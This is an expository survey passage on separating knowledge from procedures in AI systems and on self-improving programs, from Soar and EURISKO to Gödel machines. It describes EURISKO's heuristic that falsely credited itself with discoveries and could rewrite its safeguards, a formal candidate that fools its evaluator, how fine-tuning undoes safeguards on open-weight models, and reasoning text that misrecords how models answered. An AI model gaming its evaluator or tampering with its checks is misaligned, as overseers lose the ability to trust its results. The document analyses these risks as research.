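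A model can also learn procedures before it has any facts to apply them to. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on strings of symbols generated by simple programs. The tasks included closing nested brackets, sorting lists and removing duplicates from them. The strings contain no information about the world. After this short warm-up, the models trained as usual on English, computer code or mathematics problems.

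Practice with brackets raised very small networks' accuracy from 10% to 98% at finding one item in a list of 30 pairs. In larger networks, a warm-up of about 2 million tokens, or 0.1% to 0.3% of the training data, was enough to improve later learning. After a warm-up, models needed only 55% of the English text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics to predict as well as models trained on all of it. The improvement persisted in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

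Two controls suggest that the networks had learned something specific. Shuffling the symbols within each string removed the benefit, even though the networks still saw each symbol just as often. Shuffling the learned weights within each layer removed most of it, so the warm-up had done more than set the weights to a convenient size.

Jiang and colleagues then kept only some of the warmed-up weights and reset the rest. For pure code, most of the benefit came from the attention weights. For English, most came from the feed-forward weights, which many researchers believe store a model's facts. The warm-up data contained no facts, so those weights must also do something else useful for language. This is another reason to doubt that facts and methods are stored separately in a standard network.

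A longer experiment gave a less favourable result for sorting and similar tasks. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) used formal proofs as the warm-up, with steps such as deriving Q from "P" and "if P then Q". A model with 254 million parameters trained on 2.5 billion tokens of proofs and then on about 100 billion tokens of text, at least ten times as much text as most earlier studies used.

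The proof-trained model reached 80% accuracy on a set of elementary language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model with no warm-up. At the end it scored 87.4%, against 77.3% with no warm-up and 76.8% with a warm-up on sorting, removing duplicates and combining lists. The simpler tasks had therefore lost their advantage on this measure by the end of a long run. The comparison may slightly overstate the benefit of the proofs, because it includes only tasks on which at least one of the warmed-up models reached 80%. All the warm-ups improved perplexity by only about 1%.

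*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) examines which skills the practice improves and when it has to happen. The warm-up task was to track changes to a stack, a list from which one can remove only the newest item. If a program adds A, adds B, removes one item and adds C, the stack holds A and C. The practice used about 1% of the training tokens.

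After the usual language training and some practice on the target task, the warmed-up models were better at questions that need several facts in sequence, such as where a film's director was born. The largest gain was 3.9 points on a standard measure of answer quality, in a model with 135 million parameters. The models did not consistently improve on questions that only compare two independent facts.

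The same practice helped less when it came in the middle of language training, and it brought no average gain on these questions when it came afterwards. The exact task mattered as much as the timing. When Shinnick and colleagues replaced the stack with a queue, from which the program removes the oldest item, the models did worse on these questions than models with no warm-up. If the practice had taught a general ability to reason, such a small change should not have mattered so much. The models seem to have learned a particular way of keeping track of things, which happens to suit chains of facts.

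These experiments answer part of the question that remained after the work on edited models. A network can learn some useful procedures from data that contains no facts, and those procedures still help after it has trained on billions of tokens of ordinary text. But the procedures are elementary, and all of these models later learned their facts and more advanced methods together.

### Leaving dangerous facts out

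A developer might also want a model to be ignorant of one subject but competent at everything else. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their team, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text.

The filter first searched each document for terms on a list. Documents with at least two of the terms made up about 8% of the main training text. The strictest version removed all of these. In a gentler version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents during the last stage of training and let the harmless ones through. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

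The standard multiple-choice test of such knowledge can overstate what a model knows. A program that always picks the longest of the four options scores 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did about as well as random guessing on that version.

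The filtered models did not do noticeably worse on tests of other school and university subjects, everyday physical common sense and text comprehension. This is good evidence that a model can lack knowledge of one subject without doing worse in others. It is weaker evidence that reasoning is unaffected, since few of those questions need many steps.

The filtered models also stayed ignorant when trained further, which anyone can do to an open-weight model, one whose weights are public. A few hundred steps of training are usually enough to undo older safeguards, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of hazardous text. Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, so a small change is enough to make it share what it knows, whereas a model that never learned the subject has to be taught it.

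But the filtered models could use the missing information when the prompt included it. With the help of another AI model, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each paired with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts, much as OLMo-2 did after Merullo and colleagues' edit.

A second kind of safeguard, circuit breaking, did prevent this. It trains the model to scramble its internal signals when it processes hazardous material. The two safeguards worked well together, but none of the defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text.

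A model's ignorance therefore protects people only as long as the missing information is hard to get. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can find the information with a search tool, so can a person, and the model then adds little. This is true of a single fact, but it is less convincing for a model that can read and combine hundreds of papers, which might be most of the help a novice gets from it.

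A developer that runs the model on its own computers could use this weakness by keeping the hazardous knowledge in a separate store and opening it only to researchers it trusts. This does not work once the weights are public, because anyone can connect the model to their own store. The same applies to Co-LMLM, where an entry is as easy to restore as to delete.

Better reasoning would probably weaken the protection further. A strong reasoner may be able to infer some of the removed material from the ordinary biology that the filter left in, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model is a poor test of that. Even a strong reasoner could not deduce everything, because some hazardous knowledge consists of laboratory measurements. But a developer who relies on a model's ignorance would have to test the protection again with each more capable model.

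### The cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, would like to take the separation much further. He moved in May 2026 to the Anthropic team that runs Claude's main training, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that pre-training does two unrelated things, filling a model with knowledge and building the small internal algorithms that make it intelligent. He wants to remove most of the knowledge and keep the algorithms, which he calls the "cognitive core".

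Karpathy thinks knowledge may hold models back, because they rely on memorised material and do badly when a task is unlike anything on the internet. He says people are poor at memorising, which forces them to look for general patterns. He blames the size of today's models largely on their training text, most of which is so bad that a network uses its capacity to compress rubbish. He guesses that a model with a billion parameters could be enough if it had cleaner training text and a large model to imitate. It would have to look up many facts, but it would be able to identify the ones it lacked.

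Patel thought a billion parameters might be too many. He noted that an open model with 20 billion parameters outperformed the original GPT-4, which he put at more than a trillion. This shows that models can shrink a great deal without getting worse, but not that they did so by losing knowledge and keeping the algorithms, since better data and training methods would improve both the knowledge and the algorithms of a small model.

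The evidence that knowledge hinders reasoning is mixed. Yamin and colleagues found that stored facts interfere with reasoning from false premises, and Engram's results suggest that a network reasons better when it has less to reconstruct. Neither experiment removed the knowledge from the whole system. In *Digital Metabolism*, Peng, Fang and Sun (2026) did make a model forget, and noticed that it began to write out its arithmetic step by step. But the model had only 0.5 billion parameters and forgot just 15 facts about which country a city is in. Forgetting so few facts can hardly have freed much capacity, and the researchers accept that a side effect of the training might explain the change.

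The main objection is that reasoning may itself need a lot of background knowledge. The software engineer Sean Goedecke raises it in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* Suppose a patient who takes a statin for high cholesterol asks for healthy breakfast ideas. Grapefruit juice can raise the level of some statins in the blood to a harmful degree. A model that has never learned this could look it up in seconds, but nothing in the question prompts it to ask whether a food can interfere with a drug. A model that doesn't know where to look would have to check every item against every other, which for just 100 items means 4,950 pairs.

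Co-LMLM gives some support to this objection. Feldman and colleagues found that forcing the model to consult its store before answering raised its scores by up to 9.3 points, so when left to choose, it often failed to look up something it needed. On PopQA, most of the errors came from fetching the wrong entry, and very few from misusing the right one. These were tiny models. Larger ones would presumably choose better, but they would also use more knowledge of their own in choosing.

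Engram avoids the problem by looking up every short phrase automatically and using the gate to discard what doesn't fit. This works because the key is already in the text. But in the breakfast example, the key is a connection between two things, one of which the text doesn't mention.

Karpathy concedes part of this. He told Patel that a model which looks up everything "can't think in your head", and that the core should keep a basic curriculum and lose only the esoteric facts. The curvature edit to OLMo-2 happened to separate common facts from rare ones in a similar way. But the interaction between grapefruit and statins is fairly esoteric, and the patient still needs the model to bring it up. The core would not have to store the details of that interaction, but it would have to include the fact that foods can affect medicines, and similar general facts for every other field in which people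 might want its help. The size of such an outline is still a guess, and so is Karpathy's figure of a billion parameters.

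## How can a program use what it knows to speed itself up?

The procedures that Karpathy wants to keep in a cognitive core are learned in training and are hard to inspect. Some AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s are much easier to follow, because their builders hand-wrote the code that turned knowledge into new procedures.

### Explaining a solution once

In explanation-based learning, a program that has solved a problem by trial and error works out why the solution succeeded, keeps only the conditions that mattered, and saves them as a general rule instead of storing only the answer. When those conditions hold again, it applies the rule and skips the search.

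*Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) sets out a general version of the method. DeJong and Mooney illustrate it with a program that learns to recognise cups. The program starts with a definition of a cup as a stable, open vessel that a person can lift. It also has some general rules, for instance that people can lift a light object with a handle. It then gets a single example, a red, lightweight object with a handle, a flat bottom and a hollow that opens upwards.

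1. The program proves that the object is a cup. Being light and having a handle make it liftable, the flat bottom makes it stable, and the hollow makes it an open vessel.
2. It drops every feature that the proof did not use, such as the colour.
3. It replaces this particular object with "any object" and stores the result as a rule: anything light with a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-opening hollow is a cup.

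A program that learned from statistics would need to see cups of several colours before it could ignore colour. This program needs a single cup, but only because it already has a correct theory of what makes something a cup. The new rule follows entirely from that theory, so the program has learned nothing new about the world. It could already recognise the same objects, and now it does so faster.

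### Chunking in Soar

Soar is a problem-solving program that Allen Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom developed in the early 1980s as a step towards general intelligence. It stores its long-term knowledge as if-then rules. If the rules don't settle what to do next, Soar reaches an impasse and sets itself the subgoal of resolving it, for which it can use everything it knows. Once it succeeds, it stores a new rule, called a chunk, that goes straight from the original situation to the result. In *Chunking in Soar*, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) proposed that this simple mechanism could be the basis of all the program's learning.

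*The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) explains how Soar builds a chunk. Suppose a situation has six features, A to F. While Soar works on the subgoal, one rule uses A and B to produce G. Other rules use C, D, E and F to produce H and I, and a last rule uses H and I to produce J, which resolves the impasse. Soar traces J back through H and I to C, D, E and F. Because G wasn't used to produce J, Soar leaves out A and B, and the chunk is the rule "if C, D, E and F, then J".

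Soar creates shortcuts by analysing a record of which rules it used and what they produced. It does not read the rules themselves, which are stored in a compiled form that it cannot examine, so its self-knowledge is fairly modest.

The shortcuts could save a lot of work. *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987) describes a version of Soar that handled about a quarter of the work done by R1, the expert system for configuring computers. Chunks learned early in a run shortened the rest of it, so the whole run took between 1.7 and 3.6 times fewer steps, depending on how much guidance the programmers had already supplied. When Soar repeated the same task, its solutions were 20 to 200 times shorter. Little carried over to different tasks. In another experiment, Soar designed sorting algorithms. Designing the same algorithm again took 90% to 97% fewer decisions, while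 designing a different one took at most 20% fewer.

Most of the benefit therefore came from doing the same thing again, which is close to ordinary memory. But chunks did generalise somewhat. On simple puzzles and board games, Soar learned rules that also worked for mirror-image positions, without being told about symmetry. Chunking does not seem to have met the larger hope that it would be enough for all learning. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) lists learning from rewards and separate memories for facts and events among the later additions to Soar.

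### When a new rule costs more than it saves

Each stored rule also creates work, because the program has to check whether it applies. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, pointed out that a rule is worth keeping only if its total benefits exceed the total cost of these checks. Steven Minton later put this as a formula:

value of a rule = average saving × frequency of use − average cost of checking.

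Suppose a planner takes an average of 100 milliseconds per problem. It learns a rule that saves 40 milliseconds on half of the problems and takes 5 milliseconds per problem to check. The rule's value is 0.5 × 40 − 5, or 15 milliseconds, so the average time falls to 85 milliseconds.

The planner then learns 20 more rules. Each saves 60 milliseconds when it applies, but it applies to only one problem in 50. If each rule also takes 5 milliseconds to check, its value is 0.02 × 60 − 5, or −3.8 milliseconds. If the effects simply add up, the 20 rules raise the average time by 76 milliseconds, to 161. Every rule is true and sometimes useful, yet the planner is now much slower than before it learned anything. Researchers call this lowering of performance by added knowledge the utility problem.

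Minton tested a remedy on PRODIGY, a planning program at Carnegie Mellon University that used explanation-based learning to decide which options to try or reject. According to Zito-Wolf (1991), in *Book Review*, PRODIGY simplified each new rule to make it faster to check, then monitored it and deleted it if it took more time than it saved. Only about 20% of the rules survived. On several hundred problems in stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling machines, the surviving rules made PRODIGY two to three times as fast, nearly matching hand-written rules. Both simplifying and deleting rules were essential. Most of the useful rules came from analysing failures and conflicts between goals, not from successes.

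Zito-Wolf thought the gains should have been larger on harder problems. A rule that removes options at every step should save exponentially more work as the search gets deeper, but the published results did not clearly show this. PRODIGY learned its best rules from the simplest problems, so Minton had to order its training problems from easy to hard.

The monitoring was not reliable either. Gratch and DeJong (1992) report in *COMPOSER* that PRODIGY could end up as much as ten times slower than before it learned. PRODIGY estimated a rule's saving from a single example and ignored how rules affect one another, so it could credit the full saving to each of two rules that avoid the same dead end. Gratch and DeJong's program, COMPOSER, recorded what a new rule would have saved without letting it affect the search, and adopted the rule only when the statistics gave about 90% confidence that it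 helped. In one test domain, COMPOSER adopted no rules and outperformed three other methods that had kept a rule that took a lot of computation. Deciding whether to keep a rule was harder here than generating it, since all of these methods drew their rules from the same learning module.

Even one rule can take a lot of computation if checking it is complicated. Tambe and colleagues measured this in Soar, and the table shows five of their eight tasks.

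| Task | Reduction in steps | Increase in time per step | Overall effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms | 11.6 times | 1.1 times | 10.3 times faster |
| Measuring water with jugs | 9.1 times | 1.8 times | 5.2 times faster |
| Eight-puzzle (sliding tiles) | 6.5 times | 6.7 times | about the same |
| Placing two queens | 5.2 times | 17 times | 3 times slower |
| Magic square | 6.6 times | 25 times | 4 times slower |

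Only five new rules caused the slowdown on the magic square. Suppose a rule applies if a path of ten links leads from one point to another. If three links leave every point, the program may have to follow 3^10, or 59,049, routes to check the rule. The program is still searching, but now it does so while checking whether the rule applies. Tambe and colleagues found such rules in only four of several dozen tasks. They solved the problem by restricting the language in which Soar's rules are written, which guarantees that rules can be checked quickly but makes some tasks harder to express.

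This also illustrates a danger that Laird and colleagues had described in 1985. If a system can improve only some of its parts, the others will eventually take up most of its time. Chunking reduced the number of steps but could not change the fixed code that matched rules to situations, and on these tasks the matching became the bottleneck.

Francis and Ram's *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems* shows why the problem gets worse as a store grows. Suppose a planner without rules examines 1,000 states, each taking one unit of time, and the shortest solution passes through 10. Perfect guidance would save at most 990 units. If checking a rule takes 0.1 units and the planner checks every rule at each of the 10 states, each rule adds one unit per problem. With more than 990 rules, the planner is slower than with none. A program that consults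 its store only once per problem could hold ten times as many entries before this happened.

Holder found the same rise and fall in experiments that measured a planner's speed as it stored more and more ready-made sequences of actions. By the end of the experiments, the speed had fallen to 67% of its peak in a block-stacking world and 76% in a world of rooms and boxes. Holder notes that more learning would have lowered these figures further.

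The obvious way for a program to speed itself up is to use a better index, like the one in Engram. But a rule such as "reject any move that undoes a goal already achieved" is much harder to index, because the program has to work out whether a move undoes one of those goals.

### Specialising a program in advance

Explanation-based learning starts from an example, while partial evaluation, a similar method, starts from a whole program and whatever part of its input is known before it runs. A program called a specialiser carries out every step that depends only on the known input and leaves the remaining steps as a new, shorter program.

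Take a general function that raises x to the power n.

- If n is 0, the answer is 1.
- If n is even, find x to the power n/2 and square it.
- If n is odd, find x to the power n − 1 and multiply it by x.

Suppose a programmer knows that n will always be 5. The specialiser can then do every test on n in advance. Five is odd, so the answer is x times x⁴. Four is even, so x⁴ is the square of x², and x² is the square of x¹, which is x times 1. After simplification, the new program is x · (x²)², which takes three multiplications and no longer tests whether a number is odd, even or zero.

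The specialiser has not discovered a better way to calculate powers, though, because the trick of squaring was already in the original program. If the original had multiplied by x one step at a time, the specialised version would be x · x · x · x · x, with four multiplications. Specialising also takes time, so it saves time overall only if the new program runs often enough, as with Minton's rules. Zito-Wolf notes that researchers have proved that a form of explanation-based learning is equivalent to partial evaluation of logic programs, with the example showing which parts to specialise.

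In 1971 the Japanese computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura saw that a specialiser could also specialise programs that process other programs, including itself. An interpreter reads another program's text and carries it out. A compiler translates the text once into a form that runs directly, and usually faster. Below, spec(p, a) means the result of specialising program p to the known input a. The three Futamura projections are as follows.

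1. **spec(interpreter, program) = compiled program.** An interpreter has two inputs, the program's text and its data. If the text is known, the specialiser can do all the reading in advance. The result needs only the data, so the program has in effect been through a compiler.
2. **spec(spec, interpreter) = compiler.** Anyone who compiles many programs in this way gives the specialiser the same interpreter each time. Specialising the specialiser to that interpreter produces a program that turns any text into compiled code.
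3. **spec(spec, spec) = compiler generator.** Anyone who makes many compilers in this way gives the specialiser itself as the first input each time. Specialising it to that input produces a program that turns any interpreter into a compiler.

A group in Copenhagen led by Neil Jones got all three to work on a computer in the mid-1980s. Here a program uses complete knowledge of its own text to produce something faster, but the improvement does not continue. If an engineer gives the compiler generator the specialiser as its input, the output is spec(spec, spec), which is the same compiler generator.

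### A compiler that compiles itself

Compilers written in the language they translate reach a similar end point. Suppose a programmer has an old compiler that produces slow code, and writes the text of a new one that produces code that runs twice as fast. The times below are invented, but real compilers follow the same pattern. Each row shows a compiler translating the new compiler's text.

| Compiler used | Time taken | What it produces |
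|---|---|---|
| Old compiler | 100 seconds | Version 1, which writes fast code but runs slowly |
| Version 1 | 120 seconds | Version 2, which writes the same fast code and runs twice as fast |
| Version 2 | 60 seconds | Version 3, identical to version 2 |
| Version 3 | 60 seconds | Another identical copy |

Version 1 of the new compiler runs slowly because the old compiler translated it. When version 1 translates its own source code, it applies its better methods, so version 2 is faster. But both versions are translations of the same source code, so they follow the same method and give the same output for the same input. Another pass therefore changes nothing. Developers of the widely used compiler GCC use this as a test by building it three times and comparing the last two results. Any difference points to a bug.

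In his 2021 New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang used this case to argue against Good's intelligence explosion. Compilers have translated themselves since the 1960s, and the best modern ones are far better than the early ones, but Chiang points out that human programmers made all of that progress. Each new compiler got faster once by translating itself, but this never led to a series of ever better compilers.

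The usual reply is that a compiler cannot invent new optimisations and only applies techniques that people wrote into it. A system that could invent and test new techniques would be doing the human programmers' part of the job. I. J. Good's argument was about machines of that kind, so the compiler is not a counterexample to it. Chiang's example does refute the simpler idea that a program will keep getting better if it is repeatedly applied to itself.

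Chiang's other argument is that optimisation depends on knowing what a program is for. A compiler for a language that only processes images can match human experts, but it can't compile itself, because nobody can write a compiler in that language. A general intelligence has to cope with situations nobody has anticipated. The Mac Observer's *The Singularity* quotes Chiang's question, "How much can you optimize for generality?" This is a good objection to any plan that relies on specialisation alone, since the power function became faster only by being limited to fifth powers. But some improvements are general. Searching by repeated halving helps with any sorted list, and a general system can also add specialised shortcuts for frequent tasks while keeping its general methods, as Soar does.

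### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat had already tried to build a program that invented new methods. Laird and colleagues call programs of this kind deliberate learners, because they treat improving themselves as another problem to solve. Lenat finished his first, AM, in 1976. It began with about a hundred concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding interesting new concepts. It kept a list of possible tasks, scored them by how promising they looked, and worked on the one with the highest score.

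One heuristic was to try a weaker version of any test that almost never succeeds. AM compared pairs of lists at random and found that they were hardly ever equal, so it loosened the test for equality. One of the looser versions tested whether two lists have the same length, which led AM to the idea of number. It went on to multiplication, divisors and prime numbers, and to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians already knew all of this, but Lenat had not put it into the program.

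Then AM stopped producing good ideas, because its heuristics suited sets better than numbers and it could not write new ones. Lenat designed a successor, EURISKO, that stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept, with separate entries for its conditions, actions, creator and estimated worth. A heuristic could therefore inspect and rewrite other heuristics. The heuristic about tests that rarely succeed could apply to a heuristic that rarely succeeded, or to itself. EURISKO raised the estimated worth of heuristics that contributed to good discoveries and used them more often.

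EURISKO's best-known success was in a tournament of the science fiction game Traveller. Each player designed a fleet of warships within a fixed budget, following more than a hundred pages of rules. EURISKO simulated battles between possible fleets, studied the results and changed its designs. In 1981 it entered a large fleet of slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons, and won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and it won again with a fleet that destroyed its own damaged ships so they would not slow the others. Lenat stopped entering after the organisers indicated they would otherwise end the tournament.

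These wins are fairly good evidence that the program found designs experienced players had missed, but weaker evidence that it did so by improving itself. Lenat regularly reviewed its results and removed unpromising lines of work, and he credited the first victory 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO. The game also suited the program because the rules were exact enough for it to test fleets by simulation.

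Giving heuristics access to everything had an unexpected result. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible worth, and Lenat could not at first see what it was doing so well. It turned out to look for valuable discoveries and add its own name to the list of those responsible. It had produced nothing, but the scoring system rewarded it anyway. Safeguards were difficult to add, because heuristics could rewrite those too. Lenat eventually moved a small part of the code to where the heuristics could not change it. (Another heuristic concluded that all machine-made heuristics were bad and should be deleted. Luckily, it was one of the first that EURISKO deleted.)

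EURISKO made many random changes and kept those that scored well, so a change that raised the score without doing useful work had an advantage. The cheating heuristic therefore arose without any intention to deceive. Any self-improving system faces the same risk if it can alter its own evaluator or the records the evaluator uses.

In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox, gave a modest explanation of AM's success. AM represented concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, and invented new ones mainly by making small changes to that code. Many of these changes produced something meaningful because Lisp is so close to elementary mathematics. For example, the test for equal lists is a few lines of code that compare the first items and then do the same with the rest of the lists. If AM deletes the comparison of first items, the remaining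 code checks only whether both lists run out at the same time, so it tests whether they have equal length.

Some of the knowledge behind AM's discoveries was in the design of Lisp. As AM's concepts moved further from what Lisp can express in a few lines, random changes became less likely to produce anything useful. The heuristics had been a problem from the start, because they were long pieces of code in which a small change usually produced nonsense. EURISKO divided each heuristic into separate entries so that small changes would make sense there too. This helped, but EURISKO also stopped producing new ideas, and Lenat turned to building Cyc.

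Others doubted how much AM had done by itself. The computer scientists Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in 1984 that Lenat's written account did not match the program in important places and left out details needed to rebuild it. Lenat did not publish EURISKO's code, and nobody independently reproduced its main results. Copies of both programs turned up in a Stanford archive only around 2023. Researchers can now study how the programs work, but they can't tell from the code how much Lenat steered the original runs.

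Lenat and Brown's diagnosis doesn't depend on settling this. A program that improves itself by making small changes needs a representation in which a reasonable share of those changes are improvements, and AM did not choose its own representation. Later systems in which a language model edits an agent's code have an advantage because the model has learned from a lot of human code which changes are likely to make sense.

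### Language models that stop writing out their reasoning

A language model can also turn slow reasoning into a faster procedure through further training. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025) followed several models as they learned one kind of task by reinforcement learning, which rewarded each correct final answer. The tasks were multiple-choice questions about code in less common programming languages, school arithmetic problems, and questions that need common sense.

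At first the models' reasoning grew longer with little gain in accuracy. Then accuracy began to rise, and the reasoning stopped growing at around the point where accuracy peaked. After that, the reasoning became shorter while accuracy stayed level. By the end the models did about as well without written reasoning as with it. Singh and colleagues compare this to a person who first has to think through every step of a skill and later does it automatically.

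They also tested each model on the two kinds of task it had not practised. Its performance on these began to fall quickly once its reasoning started to shorten after peaking in length, and it fell further as training continued. The shorter reasoning may not have caused this loss, because long training on one narrow task often damages a model's other abilities. The training could have caused both the shortening and the loss.

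It is also unclear how much of the reasoning had moved into the weights. A model might shorten its text by leaving out padding, and Singh and colleagues warn that shorter text does not guarantee that the model has absorbed the task. While the share of correct answers rose, the share of written reasoning that was both accurate and complete fell. The text may therefore have been an unreliable record of how the models reached their answers, even before they could answer without it.

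If the models did absorb the task, the result resembles chunking but has a different drawback. Soar adds new rules without changing the old ones, so it keeps its earlier abilities but takes longer to check its growing store of rules. An ordinary language model takes about as long to process a token after training as before, however much it has learned. But training changes weights that other tasks also use, so speeding up one task can cause mistakes on another. PRODIGY could delete a bad rule and keep the good ones, whereas a developer who restores a model's old weights also loses the new skill.

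## What limits do logic and information theory set?

PRODIGY sometimes kept rules that slowed it down, and a language model that gets faster at one task can get worse at others. A program could avoid such mistakes by changing itself only after proving that the change would help. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described such a program and named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 used statements that refer to themselves to show that any consistent system of arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable.

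### A program that waits for a proof

A Gödel machine runs an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher on the same computer. The problem solver may be quite poor. The proof searcher starts with a set of axioms.

- **The hardware:** how each instruction changes the memory, and what it costs.
- **The program:** the complete text of the initial software, including the proof searcher.
- **The environment:** whatever the builders know about it, which may be only probabilities.
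- **The goal:** a formula for utility, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

A program can include a routine that prints the program's entire text, including the routine itself.

1. The searcher tries out short programs that write proofs. They can only add axioms or apply valid rules of inference, so they cannot produce an invalid proof.
2. Such a program can also propose new code, which may replace any of the software, including the searcher.
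3. The searcher checks whether the last line of the proof has the form

   u(switch to the new code at time t) > u(do not switch at time t),

   where u is the expected utility.
4. If it does, and time t has not yet passed, the machine runs the new code.

"Do not switch" means continuing the search, which might find something better. Suppose a machine has 1,000 hours left and earns one unit an hour. A rewrite available now would double that rate. The machine also knows that after 100 hours its searcher will find a rewrite that raises the rate to three units an hour. Waiting is worth 100 + 2,700, or 2,800 units. If the first rewrite deletes the searcher, switching is worth only 2,000 units, so the machine waits. If the first rewrite keeps the searcher, switching is worth 200 + 2,700, or 2,900 units, so the machine switches.

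Schmidhuber's optimality theorem generalises this. If the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. The machine also could not cheat in quite the way EURISKO's heuristic did, because it can change its goal only if the change scores better under the old goal. But this safeguard does not help if the builders chose a bad goal. Schmidhuber notes that if the most rewarding behaviour is to repeat one simple action forever, the machine may delete most of its own software, including the searcher, to do it faster.

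The theorem doesn't guarantee a useful speed because it compares switching with waiting and sets no limit on the wait. It holds even for a machine that never finds a proof and so never changes. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of time proportional to its prior probability. If the right program consists of 50 instructions, each chosen from 20 equally likely ones, its probability is about 1 in 10^65. Even if it needed only one step to write its proof, the searcher could take around 10^65 steps to reach it. The machine may rewrite its searcher to be faster, but it must first use the slow searcher to find a proof for that rewrite.

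Knowledge would make the search much faster. Schmidhuber ends by asking which generally useful theorems to give the machine at the start, so that it does not have to prove them from scratch. If what the machine knew about proofs raised the probability of the right program from 1 in 10^65 to 1 in 10^10, the search would be 10^55 times as fast, with no change to the machine's logic.

### The fastest algorithm, apart from its constants

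Marcus Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) describes a way to compute the answer a correct but slow program would give for an input x. The method divides the computer's time between three jobs.

- One job gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs in order. Whenever a proof shows that some program always gives the same answers as the slow one within a certain time bound, it adds that program to a list.
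- Another job, also with 10%, calculates what those time bounds are for the input x.
- The last job gets 80% and runs the program with the lowest bound so far. It runs it for one step, then starts again and runs it for two, then four, then eight, so that it can change to a better program between runs.

Let p be any program that provably solves the problem, with a proven time bound t(x). Hutter showed that his algorithm takes at most

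5 · t(x) + d · (time to calculate t(x)) + c,

where c and d depend on p but not on x. The restarts can cost a factor of four, and the last job gets only 80% of the time, so the total factor is 4 ÷ 0.8, or 5. Nobody has to know p in advance. If a brilliant program for the problem exists, and somebody could prove that it works and how fast it is, Hutter's algorithm will match it to within a factor of five on large enough inputs.

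The constants, whose bounds Hutter calls "tremendous", make this impractical. The first job may have to check every proof up to the length of the one it needs, and the number of possible proofs doubles with each extra bit. For a proof of L bits, Hutter's bound on c is 40 × 2^(L+1) times a term that grows like L². A proof of 1,000 bits is about 125 characters long, and c would be more than 10^300 steps. A computer that had performed 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10^35. The other constant, d, doubles with each extra bit in the program and its time bound.

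The constant c doesn't grow with the input x, so it becomes negligible for large enough inputs, but nobody will ever have inputs that large. Schmidhuber criticises Hutter's algorithm because its proof searcher is fixed, so these overheads recur every time. A Gödel machine could in principle remove them, but only after its own slow search had found the necessary proof.

### No perfect judge of improvements

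A Gödel machine ignores any improvement that it cannot prove. Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out an ideal evaluator, which would accept every improvement and reject everything else. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute, such as "outputs 1 when given 0". If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

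*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to self-improvement. Suppose an agent scores 1 if it outputs 1 and 0 otherwise, and the current agent scores 0. A candidate replacement contains a copy of the evaluator, which it uses to predict whether it will be accepted. It outputs 0 if it will be accepted and 1 if it will be rejected. The evaluator therefore either accepts a change that is no improvement or rejects one that is.

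Moser and colleagues show that this limit also applies to an evaluator that uses random numbers and may be wrong up to a third of the time. It applies, too, to a program that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals that contains one. They present the candidate as a formal version of systems that learn to exploit their evaluators. The comparison is a bit loose, since EURISKO's cheating heuristic did not need to predict anything. It scored well because the scoring system was easy to fool.

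The theorem leaves plenty of room for a system to improve its algorithms, because it is about judging all programs. For example, it is easy to prove that x · (x²)² always equals x⁵ and takes fewer multiplications than multiplying by x one step at a time. An evaluator that may answer "don't know" can accept changes like this without ever being wrong, though it will miss some improvements, as people do.

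Another way out is to consider only a fixed number of candidates and judge each by a test of fixed length. A program can then run every test and reliably find an improvement if there is one, but the improvement is guaranteed only on that test. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which each one raises the test score and lowers the true score. For example, a test might measure only an agent's first hour of work, and each new version might do slightly better in that hour by leaving more problems for the second. For a system that changes itself many times, this is a more practical worry than the self-contradicting candidate, because every change passes its test. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that results like Rice's limit recursive self-improvement without ruling it out, which seems right.

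### Trusting a successor

A further difficulty arises when the new version will also act on proofs, because the old version has to approve it before seeing any of them. If both versions use the same logic, the old version cannot establish that whatever the new version proves is true. Without that premise, it cannot use the natural argument for approval, which is that the new version will act well because it will do only what it can prove to be good.

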